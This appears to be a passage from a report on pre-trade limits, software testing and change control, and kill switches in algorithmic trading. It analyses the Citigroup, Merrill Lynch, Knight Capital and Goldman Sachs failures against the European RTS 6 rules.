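While the algorithm was selling, other controls suspended 242 orders, most because they were generating too many messages. Staff responsible for monitoring the trading did not connect the alerts with the falling market. The trader found the mistake after checking the desk's overall exposure at 9:07 and managed to cancel the orders at 9:10:30 after several attempts. In just under 14 minutes, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount.

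An index of continental European shares fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes, and the drop lasted only a few minutes. The orders traded on exchanges in 13 countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The episode, which ESMA calls a flash crash "in the Nordics", led European supervisors to review firms' pre-trade controls. The FCA says only that the sale "coincided with" the fall, but the sale's size, speed and spread across so many shares make it the obvious explanation.

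Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling early. The PRA's penalty also covered earlier failures and was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it.

### Which limit would have stopped it

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and the limit was $4 billion on the day of the error. The London desk had no such block. The mistaken basket was 111 times the New York limit, so the same control in London would have cancelled the whole basket before any order reached the algorithm. Citigroup introduced a block in London 11 days after the error.

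A second control was missing for orders sent to the algorithm. The London system had a hard limit on orders sent directly to exchanges, set at 95 per cent of the average number of that company's shares traded in a day. The FCA found that this limit would have blocked every order in the basket.

A lower limit on individual orders would have helped less. After the error, Citigroup cut that limit from $2 billion to $250 million. At the new level, the 284 orders that reached the algorithm could have been worth at most $71 billion (284 × $250 million), which is far below $189 billion but still more than 1,200 times the intended sale. A limit of $25 million would have stopped all 284 orders, since each was larger than that. Citigroup's system did compare them with that figure, but it only sent an information alert when an order exceeded it.

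| Hard block | Setting on 2 May 2022 | Alternative setting | Most that could have reached the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value of basket | None | $4bn | Nothing |
| Order as a share of average daily volume | None for these orders | 95% | Nothing |
| Value of each order | $2bn | $250m | $71bn |
| Value of each order | $2bn | $25m | Nothing |

The New York limit was not especially strict either. Entering dollars in the box for units multiplied the size of the order by about 7,684. A $4 billion limit would block an order with this mistake only if the trader meant to sell more than about $520,000 of shares. It would also allow a mistaken basket worth $3.9 billion, nearly three times what Citigroup actually sold. But the algorithm would have sold that basket much more slowly than the $189 billion one, giving staff more time to notice.

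One of the controls that operated during the sale was also too loose. It suspended an order if the share's price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the COVID pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years. At 15 per cent, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The old threshold would have reduced the sale but could not have prevented it, because this control acts only after prices move.

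Citigroup had received warnings about these weaknesses. In August 2020, the PRA told regulated firms that automatic hard and soft blocks on large trades were important. That month, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody in the region was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. In November, a trader on the desk that later made the $444 billion error closed a pop-up that pointed to a real problem, and explained that traders saw the pop-up often. The PRA also found that equity derivatives traders had changed a limit in another system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they had not known they needed. Of those changes, 31 raised the limit.

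The existing controls prevented much greater damage. The hard blocks stopped 56 per cent of the basket by value, and less than 1 per cent of the rest was sold, partly because the algorithm sold slowly and the trader cancelled the order. The case is still unusually direct evidence that pre-trade limits can contain an error. Two other limits were missing, and either would have prevented the sale.

### Limits too high to matter

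Merrill Lynch had installed all the main checks. According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, its orders had to pass hard limits on quantity, value and price, and a check for duplicates. But senior managers in its business units set the thresholds so high that hardly any mistake would reach them. In July 2011, when brokers first had to comply with the US rule, most orders from one large unit faced a value limit of $250 million and a quantity limit of 5 million to 25 million shares.

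The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) gives the example of a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. Merrill's limit for a single order was 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading. The SEC found that the firm had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. The share prices of Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys briefly fell by 99 per cent.

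The Qualys order was for 381,020 shares, less than a tenth of the lowest quantity limit. The customer had wanted to sell that many, but Merrill entered the order with the wrong algorithm, and the price collapsed in under two seconds. In another case, a customer wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day, but a trader sent the whole order for immediate execution.

In both cases the order was the right size but was executed too quickly. A quantity that is safe to sell over a day can be dangerous to sell in a second, so a firm needs a lower limit for orders that go straight to the market than for parent orders that an algorithm will sell gradually. After the SEC began its investigation, Merrill reduced some of its 25-million-share limits to 50,000 shares. A 50,000-share limit on orders for immediate execution would have stopped both mistakes.

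Merrill's periodic reviews concluded that the controls were working as expected. They tested whether the system would reject an order above the limit, but not whether the limit was low enough to catch a plausible error. The SEC also found that Merrill had violated the requirement for annual certification by its chief executive in 2013 and 2014. Merrill neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule and slightly more than Knight Capital had paid over a faulty software release. Six exchanges fined it a further $3 million. *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* reports that some desks had also failed to introduce a price check by the July 2011 deadline.

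### The cost of blocking a genuine order

Very low limits would prevent nearly all large errors, but they would also block orders that clients wanted. Another incident at Citigroup, in May 2018, shows that blocking such orders can also do harm. A client was moving its shares from another bank, and Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares in one company at the day's closing price. The two orders should have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order.

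Staff saw that the purchase had failed and split it into two, but only the first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time. They noticed only after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. Citigroup had therefore bought 2 million shares with no price limit and no matching sale, which pushed the price up. The price fell back the next morning and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as intended, and Citigroup should have split the orders in advance. But the limit blocked a genuine trade and left staff to repair it in a hurry, which helped cause the kind of price jump that such limits exist to prevent.

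The right threshold also depends on how volatile the market is. In a calm market, a limit that suspends orders after a 5 per cent price move will mostly catch errors. In March 2020 it would have stopped many genuine orders, so Citigroup had good reason to raise it, but not to keep it raised for two years.

Better design can reduce the conflict. A limit based on a share's usual trading volume can be strict for a small company and generous for a large one, whereas a single number for all shares will be wrong for many of them. A quick review by someone other than the trader can release a genuine order that a hard block has caught. ESMA expects firms to record how often each control is triggered and to use those figures when they review their limits. A block that is never triggered may be set too high, as at Merrill, and traders will learn to dismiss a warning that appears many times a day.

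Some conflict will remain, and firms have a reason to resolve it by setting their limits too high. A firm bears the cost of delaying a genuine order and may lose the client, while other investors bear part of the cost of a mistaken one. On 2 May 2022, anyone whose stop order sold European shares near the bottom lost money because of Citigroup's mistake, and the $48 million does not include those losses. Fines can correct this incentive, but both the SEC and the British regulators imposed theirs only after the bad limits had disrupted markets.

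## Testing, staged release and control of software changes

Testing and change control are meant to find faults before a trading program sends any orders, whereas pre-trade limits stop bad orders one at a time. Articles 5 to 11 of RTS 6 set out the testing and change control process for firms in the EU, and Britain kept the same rules after Brexit. Firms carry out nearly all the checks themselves. In the best-known failure of change control, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 because a technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers.

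### From design to release

Article 5 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have a set method for developing and testing its trading algorithms. The method must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and that it complies with RTS 6 and the exchange's rules. The algorithm must also keep working in a stressed market without adding to the disorder, and staff must be able to switch it off if necessary. A person designated by senior management then authorises the release, but this person does not have to be independent of the team that wrote the algorithm.

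Article 6 requires firms to run conformance tests, which check that a program's orders interact with the exchange's matching software as intended and that the program reads the exchange's data correctly. Firms must repeat the tests before any material update to the program and whenever the exchange materially changes its own systems. A program can pass and still trade disastrously, because the tests cover only these basic functions. Culley's *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a study based on interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021, quotes one who thought that relying on the exchange's test "would just tick boxes" and whose firm ran its own tests to a higher standard.

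Under Article 7, the firm must test the program's behaviour in an environment separate from live trading. It can build this environment or use one from an exchange, an access provider or a software vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. An earlier mistake at Knight shows why separation matters. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight ran a disaster recovery test with artificial data one weekend in October 2011. On Monday morning, one desk's system was still using the test data to generate quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. When ESMA (2021) reviewed the EU rules, some firms asked for a less strict separation, and ESMA answered that experimenting with new algorithms still carried risks.

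Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before release on the number of instruments the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The firm might start the market-making program in ten shares on one exchange, with a maximum position of €200,000. If a fault that the tests missed made the program buy until it reached that limit, and the shares then fell by 10 per cent, the firm would lose about €20,000. The limits therefore reduce the firm's losses even from faults nobody has thought of. But Article 8 lets the firm choose the limits and does not say when the firm may raise them. A firm can therefore comply without releasing the program in stages, by setting high limits on the first day and never changing them.

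### Checks on a running program

Once the program is trading, Article 11 requires someone designated by senior management to review each material change to the live system before the firm makes it. A larger change needs a deeper review. The firm must tell the traders in charge, the compliance staff and the risk managers about any change in what its systems do. Article 5 requires the firm to record what each material change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

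Article 10 requires a yearly stress test at twice the peak message count and twice the peak trading volume of the previous six months. If the market-making program's systems handled at most 50,000 messages a second in that time, the firm would test them at 100,000. The software vendor Trading Technologies (2017) reported testing at 2.5 times the six-month peaks and passing every test.

This tests a system's capacity more than its trading decisions. A system can process twice the usual number of messages and still sell into a market with no buyers. A crisis also drops out of the calculation after six months. By October 2020, a firm could have left out its busiest days of March, when the pandemic hit markets. Several respondents to ESMA's consultation cited the pandemic when they asked to choose more realistic scenarios.

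The stress test is part of the annual self-assessment under Article 9. The firm's risk managers review its algorithms, approval process, plans for disruptions and overall compliance, and write a validation report. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. Senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies.

| Step | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
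| Approval (Article 5) | Whether the program is ready for release | A person designated by the firm's senior management |
| Conformance test (Article 6) | Whether the program works with the exchange's systems | The firm, with the exchange or access provider |
| Behaviour test (Article 7) | How the program acts in normal and stressed markets | The firm, sometimes using another organisation's test environment |
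| Release limits (Article 8) | How much the program may trade | The firm |
| Self-assessment (Article 9) | Whether the algorithms and controls comply | The firm's risk managers, internal auditors and senior management |
| Stress test (Article 10) | Whether the systems can handle twice the recent peak | The firm |
| Change review (Article 11) | Whether a proposed change is safe to make | A person designated by the firm's senior management |

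Public supervisors mostly see this work through the firm's documents. In 2021, ESMA reported that self-assessments varied so much in detail that supervisors found them hard to compare. It had suggested a standard template but dropped the idea after a slight majority of respondents objected that one format could not suit every firm. ESMA then proposed that firms assess themselves every two years instead of every year, but always send the result to their supervisor. In its 2026 guidance, ESMA still describes an annual exercise and asks firms to state whether they comply with each article of RTS 6.

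In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025, examined the latest self-assessments and validation reports of ten firms that trade with their own money. These documents had improved since a 2018 review, but their detail still varied significantly, according to Hogan Lovells' *FCA publishes observations following a multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*. Some firms had poorly defined procedures for conformance testing, and some gave their boards too little information about new releases, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. The FCA followed up with two firms by using attestations, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it has made or will make the necessary improvements, so the follow-up relied partly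 on the firms' own word.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. An automatic router, one of its main systems, split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC traced the failure to a function in the router called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.

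When Power Peg was in use, it counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router's software and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if Power Peg was switched on, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no setting, to activate the new code. From 27 July, staff installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on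 the eighth.

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when Knight began to process pre-market orders. By the time the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before then or used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

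After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still present on those servers, so new customer orders activated it there too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling 397 million shares. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would not have helped. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted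 for over half of the trading.

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already fully in force. Knight had controls on orders before they reached the router, but too few on orders leaving it, and it did not compare the two. Many of the unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop new orders.

Knight's reviews had missed these problems. Its compliance department, working with business and technology staff, had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After the $7.5 million loss in October 2011, Knight fixed the system involved but did not check whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The annual certificate its chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes"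 to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was accidental but still found the certificate defective.

In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was the first case under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and trading controls. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger reason to check their software releases than the penalty did.

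### Would the European rules have prevented it?

RTS 6 is more specific about software than Rule 15c3-5. Knight's 2012 failure is a useful test of whether that extra detail would help, even though RTS 6 did not exist then and does not govern a US broker's domestic trading.

| What happened at Knight | Closest duty in RTS 6 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the counting function without retesting Power Peg | Retest after substantial changes (Article 5) | Would have exposed the fault if the tests included unused code |
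| Left old code on live servers | None that is specific | Depends on the firm's own procedures |
| Missed one server during installation | Review before a material change (Article 11) | Uncertain, because the review comes before the installation |
| Released the new function without an automatic cap on total orders or positions | Preset limits (Article 8) | Would have reduced the loss if the limits blocked further orders |
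| Did not act on 97 emails | Live monitoring (Article 16) | Would have helped only if the monitoring staff treated the emails as alerts |
| Let the router repeat orders without limit | Throttle on repeated execution (Article 15) | Would have stopped the router after a set number of repetitions |
| Removed working code during the emergency | Review before a material change (Article 11) | Might have stopped a harmful repair, but would have taken time |
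| Reviewed its controls without considering a router failure | Annual self-assessment (Article 9) | Probably little, because Knight already carried out similar reviews |

The missed server is the hardest failure for testing to catch. Tests in a separate environment would have used the new code, which worked, while the eighth server was running different code. Finding the fault required checking after installation that every live server was running the tested version. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring this check could have prevented the incident. Article 11 does not clearly require it, so a firm could review a change carefully, install it badly and still have followed the article's wording.

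Knight had released the software in stages, but the stages gave it little protection. It installed the code on more servers each day, yet the programme that would use the code did not start until 1 August, so the earlier days were unlikely to produce orders that would reveal the fault. It would have been safer to send a few orders through each server on the first morning and compare the results before allowing more. The limits in Article 8 are closer to this approach because they restrict how much a program can trade, not just where it is installed.

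### When a change is big enough to test

Most of these duties apply only to a "material change" or a "substantial update", and RTS 6 defines neither. According to Linklaters, some firms in the FCA's 2025 review had not clearly documented what they counted as material. A firm that defines the term narrowly can avoid many tests.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines a material change broadly, as any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk or compliance of an algorithm, system or strategy. It also lists changes after which firms should consider retesting:

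- changes to how the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity;
- changes to order types, to the way it splits orders or to how it routes them;
- use of the algorithm in new instruments, venues or types of asset;
- changes to risk limits, alerts or the kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders;
- new suppliers or data feeds, and changes to trading systems or market access;
- retraining or modifying a machine-learning component.

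Knight's 2005 change to the counting function would fall under this definition because it altered when Power Peg stopped trading. Two of Citigroup's changes in London would also qualify. The firm raised a price threshold in March 2020, and in January 2021 it removed some checks, which accidentally disabled others. In all three cases, staff could have believed that they were not changing the trading strategy.

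The last item covers retraining, which a conventional software review could miss. Retraining a machine-learning component on new data can alter its decisions even if nobody edits the code, so a firm that tests only after code changes would not test the retrained program.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the market-making firm increases the size of its orders by 2 per cent every week. No single increase looks important, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times their original size (1.02 to the power of 52). Reviewers who compare each version only with the previous week's will never see more than a 2 per cent change, so they need to compare it with the last fully tested version.

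Firms also have to decide what counts as one strategy for testing. Some may treat trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy, in which case one test could cover programs that behave very differently. Others may claim to run thousands of strategies. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic, in one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined objective such as market making, which leaves room for judgement. The list of changes that call for retesting describes only good practice, so a firm that does not retest after every listed change is not automatically breaking the law.

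### The market that a firm cannot test

As the flash crash showed, a firm cannot test the other programs that its own will meet. Firms usually run a backtest, which tests the program on recorded market data that does not change in response to its trades. In the earlier example of an algorithm that sells 9 per cent of volume, a backtest with a recorded volume of 10,000 contracts a minute would show steady sales of 900 a minute. It would miss the feedback that occurs when resales raise the volume and the algorithm sells more as a result.

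Nick Idelson, technical director of the trading technology company TraderServe, told the trade publication A-Team Insight that backtests are inadequate for this reason and that firms need test environments that respond to their programs. His company may profit from this conclusion, but the conclusion also follows from how a backtest works.

*An Agent-Based Financial Market Simulator* describes a simulated market in which artificial traders react to each other's orders. Testers can adjust these traders to create conditions that rarely occur in real markets, but the traders choose from strategies that someone has defined in advance. The simulator can show what happens if other firms sell when prices fall, provided that the tester thought to include such firms. It cannot show how a program that a competitor keeps secret or has not yet written will respond.

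Some respondents to ESMA's 2021 review said that exchanges' test environments were suitable for checking connections, testing simple algorithms and running some stress tests, but rarely for simulating complex markets or disorderly trading. Many wanted more realistic conditions, including enough orders from others for their programs to trade with. A few said that they sometimes had to write a special version of their software to pass an exchange's certification test, so the exchange was not testing the version that would trade.

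The respondents disagreed about who should provide realistic tests. Some thought exchanges should support all realistic scenarios. Others replied that testing an algorithm's behaviour often requires simulating several venues and data sources at once, which the firm is best placed to do.

ESMA first suggested guidance on how to detect whether an algorithm amplifies price movements that have no economic cause. After the consultation, it instead proposed that the rules name the outcomes that tests must ensure, such as not contributing to excess volatility, and leave the method to each firm. This would make it clearer what firms have tested for, but it would not give them a better model of the market, and a firm could report success using a simulation that is very easy to pass.

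### Should firms test themselves?

Academics debate whether firms should have so much control over the tests. Raschner (2021), in *Algorithms put to test*, raises the possibility of mandatory market simulations. Culley cites this work as questioning whether self-testing under Article 7 is desirable public policy. A firm that tests its own program has a reason to choose easy scenarios, since a failed test delays a release that could earn money. Some respondents to ESMA's consultation wanted separate testing teams, because a developer who misunderstands a requirement when writing a program will probably repeat the mistake when testing it. Others wanted independent software to check the results.

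The main argument for self-testing is that supervisors lack the resources to examine every firm's algorithms in full and know less about them than the firms do. But the firms' own reviewers have a similar problem. One compliance specialist told Culley they could not read code, and another said compliance staff would mostly rely on what the programmer told them. One interviewee's firm hired consultants about a month before the rules took effect and asked them to do the minimum.

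Defenders of the rules also cite the lack of major incidents. Many respondents told ESMA that the rules were adequate because algorithmic trading firms had caused no major problems during the pandemic. Culley's interviewees could not recall any incident that resulted from a failure of checks before release. The interviews are weak evidence, because Culley recruited the 19 participants through a professional network, and people in the industry may not want to discuss their firms' failures. In the same months as the interviews, Citigroup's London business sent more than a million child orders after a software change had disabled its checks. Culley also notes that no major incidents had reportedly occurred outside Britain and the EU either, so RTS 6 may have had little to do with their absence.

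Outsiders can do some checks without a state testing laboratory. According to the law firm Ashurst, the FCA listed external audits among the good practices in its 2025 review. An outside auditor could confirm that a firm runs the version it tested and that someone other than the developer approved it. Knight lacked these kinds of checks. Culley proposes regulating the vendors that supply trading software to many firms. A vendor could combine its clients' historical data and run more meaningful stress tests than each client could alone. But this would help less with firms that write their own programs, including many of the fastest trading firms.

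A mandatory simulation run by a supervisor or an exchange could test several firms' programs together and would prevent firms from choosing an easy test. However, firms would have to share valuable secrets, and the tester would need to repeat the simulation as firms changed their software. The tester would also still have to guess how traders and programs would react to a crisis that none of them had been through.

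## Kill switches and live monitoring

Some faults appear only in live trading. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports that every exchange interviewed, and two-thirds of the interviewed firms that trade with their own money, had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and usually blocks new ones. It cannot reverse completed trades, so the harm it prevents depends on how soon a person or another program activates it.

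### Cancelling orders and blocking new ones

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm running 20 algorithms might have to stop all of them to be sure of stopping the faulty one.

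As worded, Article 12 covers only the cancellation of orders. If a faulty program sends hundreds of orders a second, cancelling them clears the order book only until the program sends more, so the firm also needs to block new orders. Article 14 partly fills this gap by requiring arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system. Trading Technologies' *Trading Kill Switch MiFID II* describes software that lets a risk administrator block all users, one user or one account, and lets traders cancel waiting orders from their own screens.

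ESMA expects firms to be able to suspend or terminate even an outsourced algorithm without the provider's consent. Firms also need to know exactly what their kill switch does. In 2011, some vendors' kill buttons deleted only buy orders or only sell orders, others deleted all open orders, and others closed out the firm's positions.

### Switches at the firm, the broker and the exchange

The trading firm knows which program sent each order, so it can stop one program and leave the rest running. But its kill switch may fail along with the system it is meant to stop. Flanagan's *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* (2012) quotes Michael Chin, chief executive of the risk software company Mantara, who argued for this reason that the monitoring system must sit outside the trading system. Mantara sold a device that cut a program's network connection, so Chin had a commercial interest in the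 argument.

Two failures support a rule that a trading system must stop whenever it loses contact with its risk system. Clark and Ranjan (2012) describe both in *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, which draws on interviews with five brokers that process clients' trades. At one client, a crash cut the trading system off from the risk system, and the trading system then bought $50 million of securities at the market close. Another client turned off its risk system near the close in October 2008, at the request of a company that was considering buying the firm. The risk system had been blocking a fault that nobody knew about, and without it the trading system bought $17 million to $18 million of securities within 20 seconds either side of the close. The rule would have prevented the first failure and probably the second.

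A broker's kill switch can stop a client's trading when the client's own controls have failed. Most of the brokers in Clark and Ranjan's study had a switch that only they controlled, and one could also cut the power to its clients' servers. Markets Media later reported that all the futures brokers who responded to an industry survey had a kill switch or another way to stop orders. However, a client may use several brokers, and none of them can see the client's trading through the others.

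An exchange's kill switch works even if the firm's and the broker's systems have both failed, but only on that exchange. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, the Chicago exchange's switch blocks new orders in less than a second, though cancelling waiting orders can take longer. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* says an administrator can stop a single connection, a whole trading firm, or every trading firm under one clearing firm, the company that stands behind their trades.

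CME's switch does not cancel waiting orders when the market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. It also does not cancel mass quotes, which are messages that post many prices at once. A blocked firm can send only the signals that keep its connection alive, so it cannot withdraw those quotes over that connection. On Cboe's futures exchange, a firm can choose whether to cancel its waiting orders when it blocks new ones. According to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, the block ends when someone resets it or when the exchange restarts for its next trading segment. A firm that has not repaired its program before the restart must block it again.

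Most exchanges' kill switches are fairly recent. One broker told Clark and Ranjan that the only way to stop trading at one of the largest US share-trading venues was by phone or fax. By December 2012, after Knight's loss, exchanges in the United States and Europe had begun to introduce kill switches (Flanagan, 2012, *Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*).

Some kill switches trigger automatically. On Nasdaq, a firm sets a limit on its exposure, and exceeding the limit triggers the switch. Many exchanges also offer cancellation on disconnection, which removes a firm's waiting orders if the exchange loses contact with the firm's system. Without it, the firm could have live orders that it can neither see nor change. The brokers that Clark and Ranjan interviewed did not require clients to use this function, although most clients with direct access used it.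 Some market makers may decline it because a brief network fault would remove all their quotes.

### Who watches the trading

Article 16 requires a firm to monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code, including its clients' trading, whenever the firm is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who do not report to that trader must do the monitoring, and the risk staff must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. The monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", but the article sets no specific time limit. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its contact lines periodically.

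Under Article 2, compliance staff must have constant contact with whoever can use the kill switch, or direct access to it themselves. This is useful only if they can recognise a dangerous program. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that some compliance staff poorly understood their firm's trading controls. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one, which could delay the response in an emergency.

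Citigroup's $444 billion error in May 2022 shows that a fast alert achieves little by itself. According to the FCA, the trading system generated 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order that reached the algorithm. Because of staff leave, the team that normally watched for them had handed over eight minutes before the error to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. As the market fell, the desk's staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why, but did not report the alerts.

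Citigroup also had a separate monitoring team, but its software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The firm had two sets of monitoring staff, as the rules intend, but neither stopped the sale.

### What each minute costs

The damage before a stop depends on the rate of loss and the delay:

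damage ≈ loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of $10.2 million a minute. The table uses Knight's average rates of trading, accumulating unwanted positions and losing money to estimate the totals if it had stopped sooner.

| Time until the stop | Trades | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $12 million | $0.85 million |
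| 5 minutes | 440,000 | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The estimates for the shorter delays are probably too high. Knight's staff made the fault worse partway through, so the firm may have lost money more slowly at first. A smaller position is also easier to sell without moving the price. But even at half the estimate, a five-minute delay would have cost Knight about $25 million.

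Five seconds is also the longest delay RTS 6 allows before an alert. Suppose a person receives an alert after five seconds, then takes 30 seconds to understand it, a minute to reach someone with authority and 10 seconds to press the switch. Trading stops after 105 seconds, and at Knight's pace the firm has lost $18 million by then, even though everyone acted quickly.

Slow risk calculations add to the delay. One broker in Clark and Ranjan's study used a risk system that took five to six minutes to calculate its exposure. A client losing money as fast as Knight did could lose more than $50 million before the broker's screen showed the problem.

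Knight needed guidance on shutdowns as well as better information. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace the large ones. They had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they searched for the cause while it kept trading.

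Citigroup's orders were live for 13 minutes and 50 seconds, and about three-quarters of that time passed before the trader noticed the error. Clear alerts that reached the right person would have helped Citigroup more than a rule telling staff to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, which is what Knight needed.

An automatic limit avoids both kinds of delay. Knight's account had a $2 million limit, but it did not block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so a limit that blocked orders at $2 million would have taken effect in less than a second. Automatic limits therefore have to come first, with a person at the switch as a backup for faults the limits miss.

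### Automatic stops and human overrides

Almost all the participants at an SEC meeting on market technology in October 2012 supported kill switches, but they disagreed about automatic ones. *Discussion of Securities Market "Kill Switch" Dominates SEC Roundtable* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) reports that Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, thought automatic switches could do more harm than manual ones because they are as likely to malfunction as any other software. Jamil Nazrali of the trading firm Citadel wanted exchanges to give each firm a separate connection for canceling its own orders.

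People can also undo an automatic stop that has worked. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned conditional options orders into live ones, all priced at $1. According to the SEC (2015), the bank sent about 16,000 mispriced orders to exchanges in less than an hour. Goldman had automatic blocks that shut off outgoing messages when their rate passed a set level, but an employee lifted several of these blocks. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee worked in the unit monitoring the bank's trading systems and believed he had the authority to lift the blocks, and that nobody objected.

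About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the market's opening. The exchanges later cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices, and Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that staff responsible for the blocks did not fully understand the bank's policies on them. A firm therefore has to control who can restart trading as carefully as who can stop it. RTS 6 requires this for the throttle on repeated execution, which only a designated staff member may reset.

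Steinberg's objection is strongest when an automatic stop takes an action that is hard to reverse. If a program wrongly blocks new orders, the firm misses some trades until a person lifts the block, but if it wrongly sells the firm's positions, the firm may be unable to buy them back at the same price. At one broker in Clark and Ranjan's study, when a client exceeded a limit, the software prepared orders to close the client's positions but held them briefly so that staff could intervene.

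Few successful stops are publicly documented, perhaps because a runaway program caught early rarely leads to an investigation. Clark and Ranjan describe one from 2009, when a trading venue failed to acknowledge orders for almost two minutes and a client's program sent 999,000 of them. The venue's staff noticed, called the firm and deleted the orders at its request. Although staff had caught the problem, the venue then set an automatic limit on the number of messages to prevent a repeat, and stopped accepting new ones from a firm until it had acknowledged the earlier ones.

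### What remains after the stop

If Knight had stopped after five minutes, it would still have held about $740 million of unwanted positions. Someone has to sell or buy back such positions, and prices may move further in the meantime. The client that had turned off its risk system in 2008 could not pay the deposit required for its trades, so its broker had to take over the positions.

A stop can also leave a firm only partly hedged. Suppose a program buys $10 million of an exchange-traded fund and sells the underlying shares to offset the risk. If the switch stops it after it has sold $4 million of shares, the other $6 million of the fund is unhedged, and a 2 per cent fall costs the firm $120,000. Article 14 therefore requires a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and the firm must be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading.

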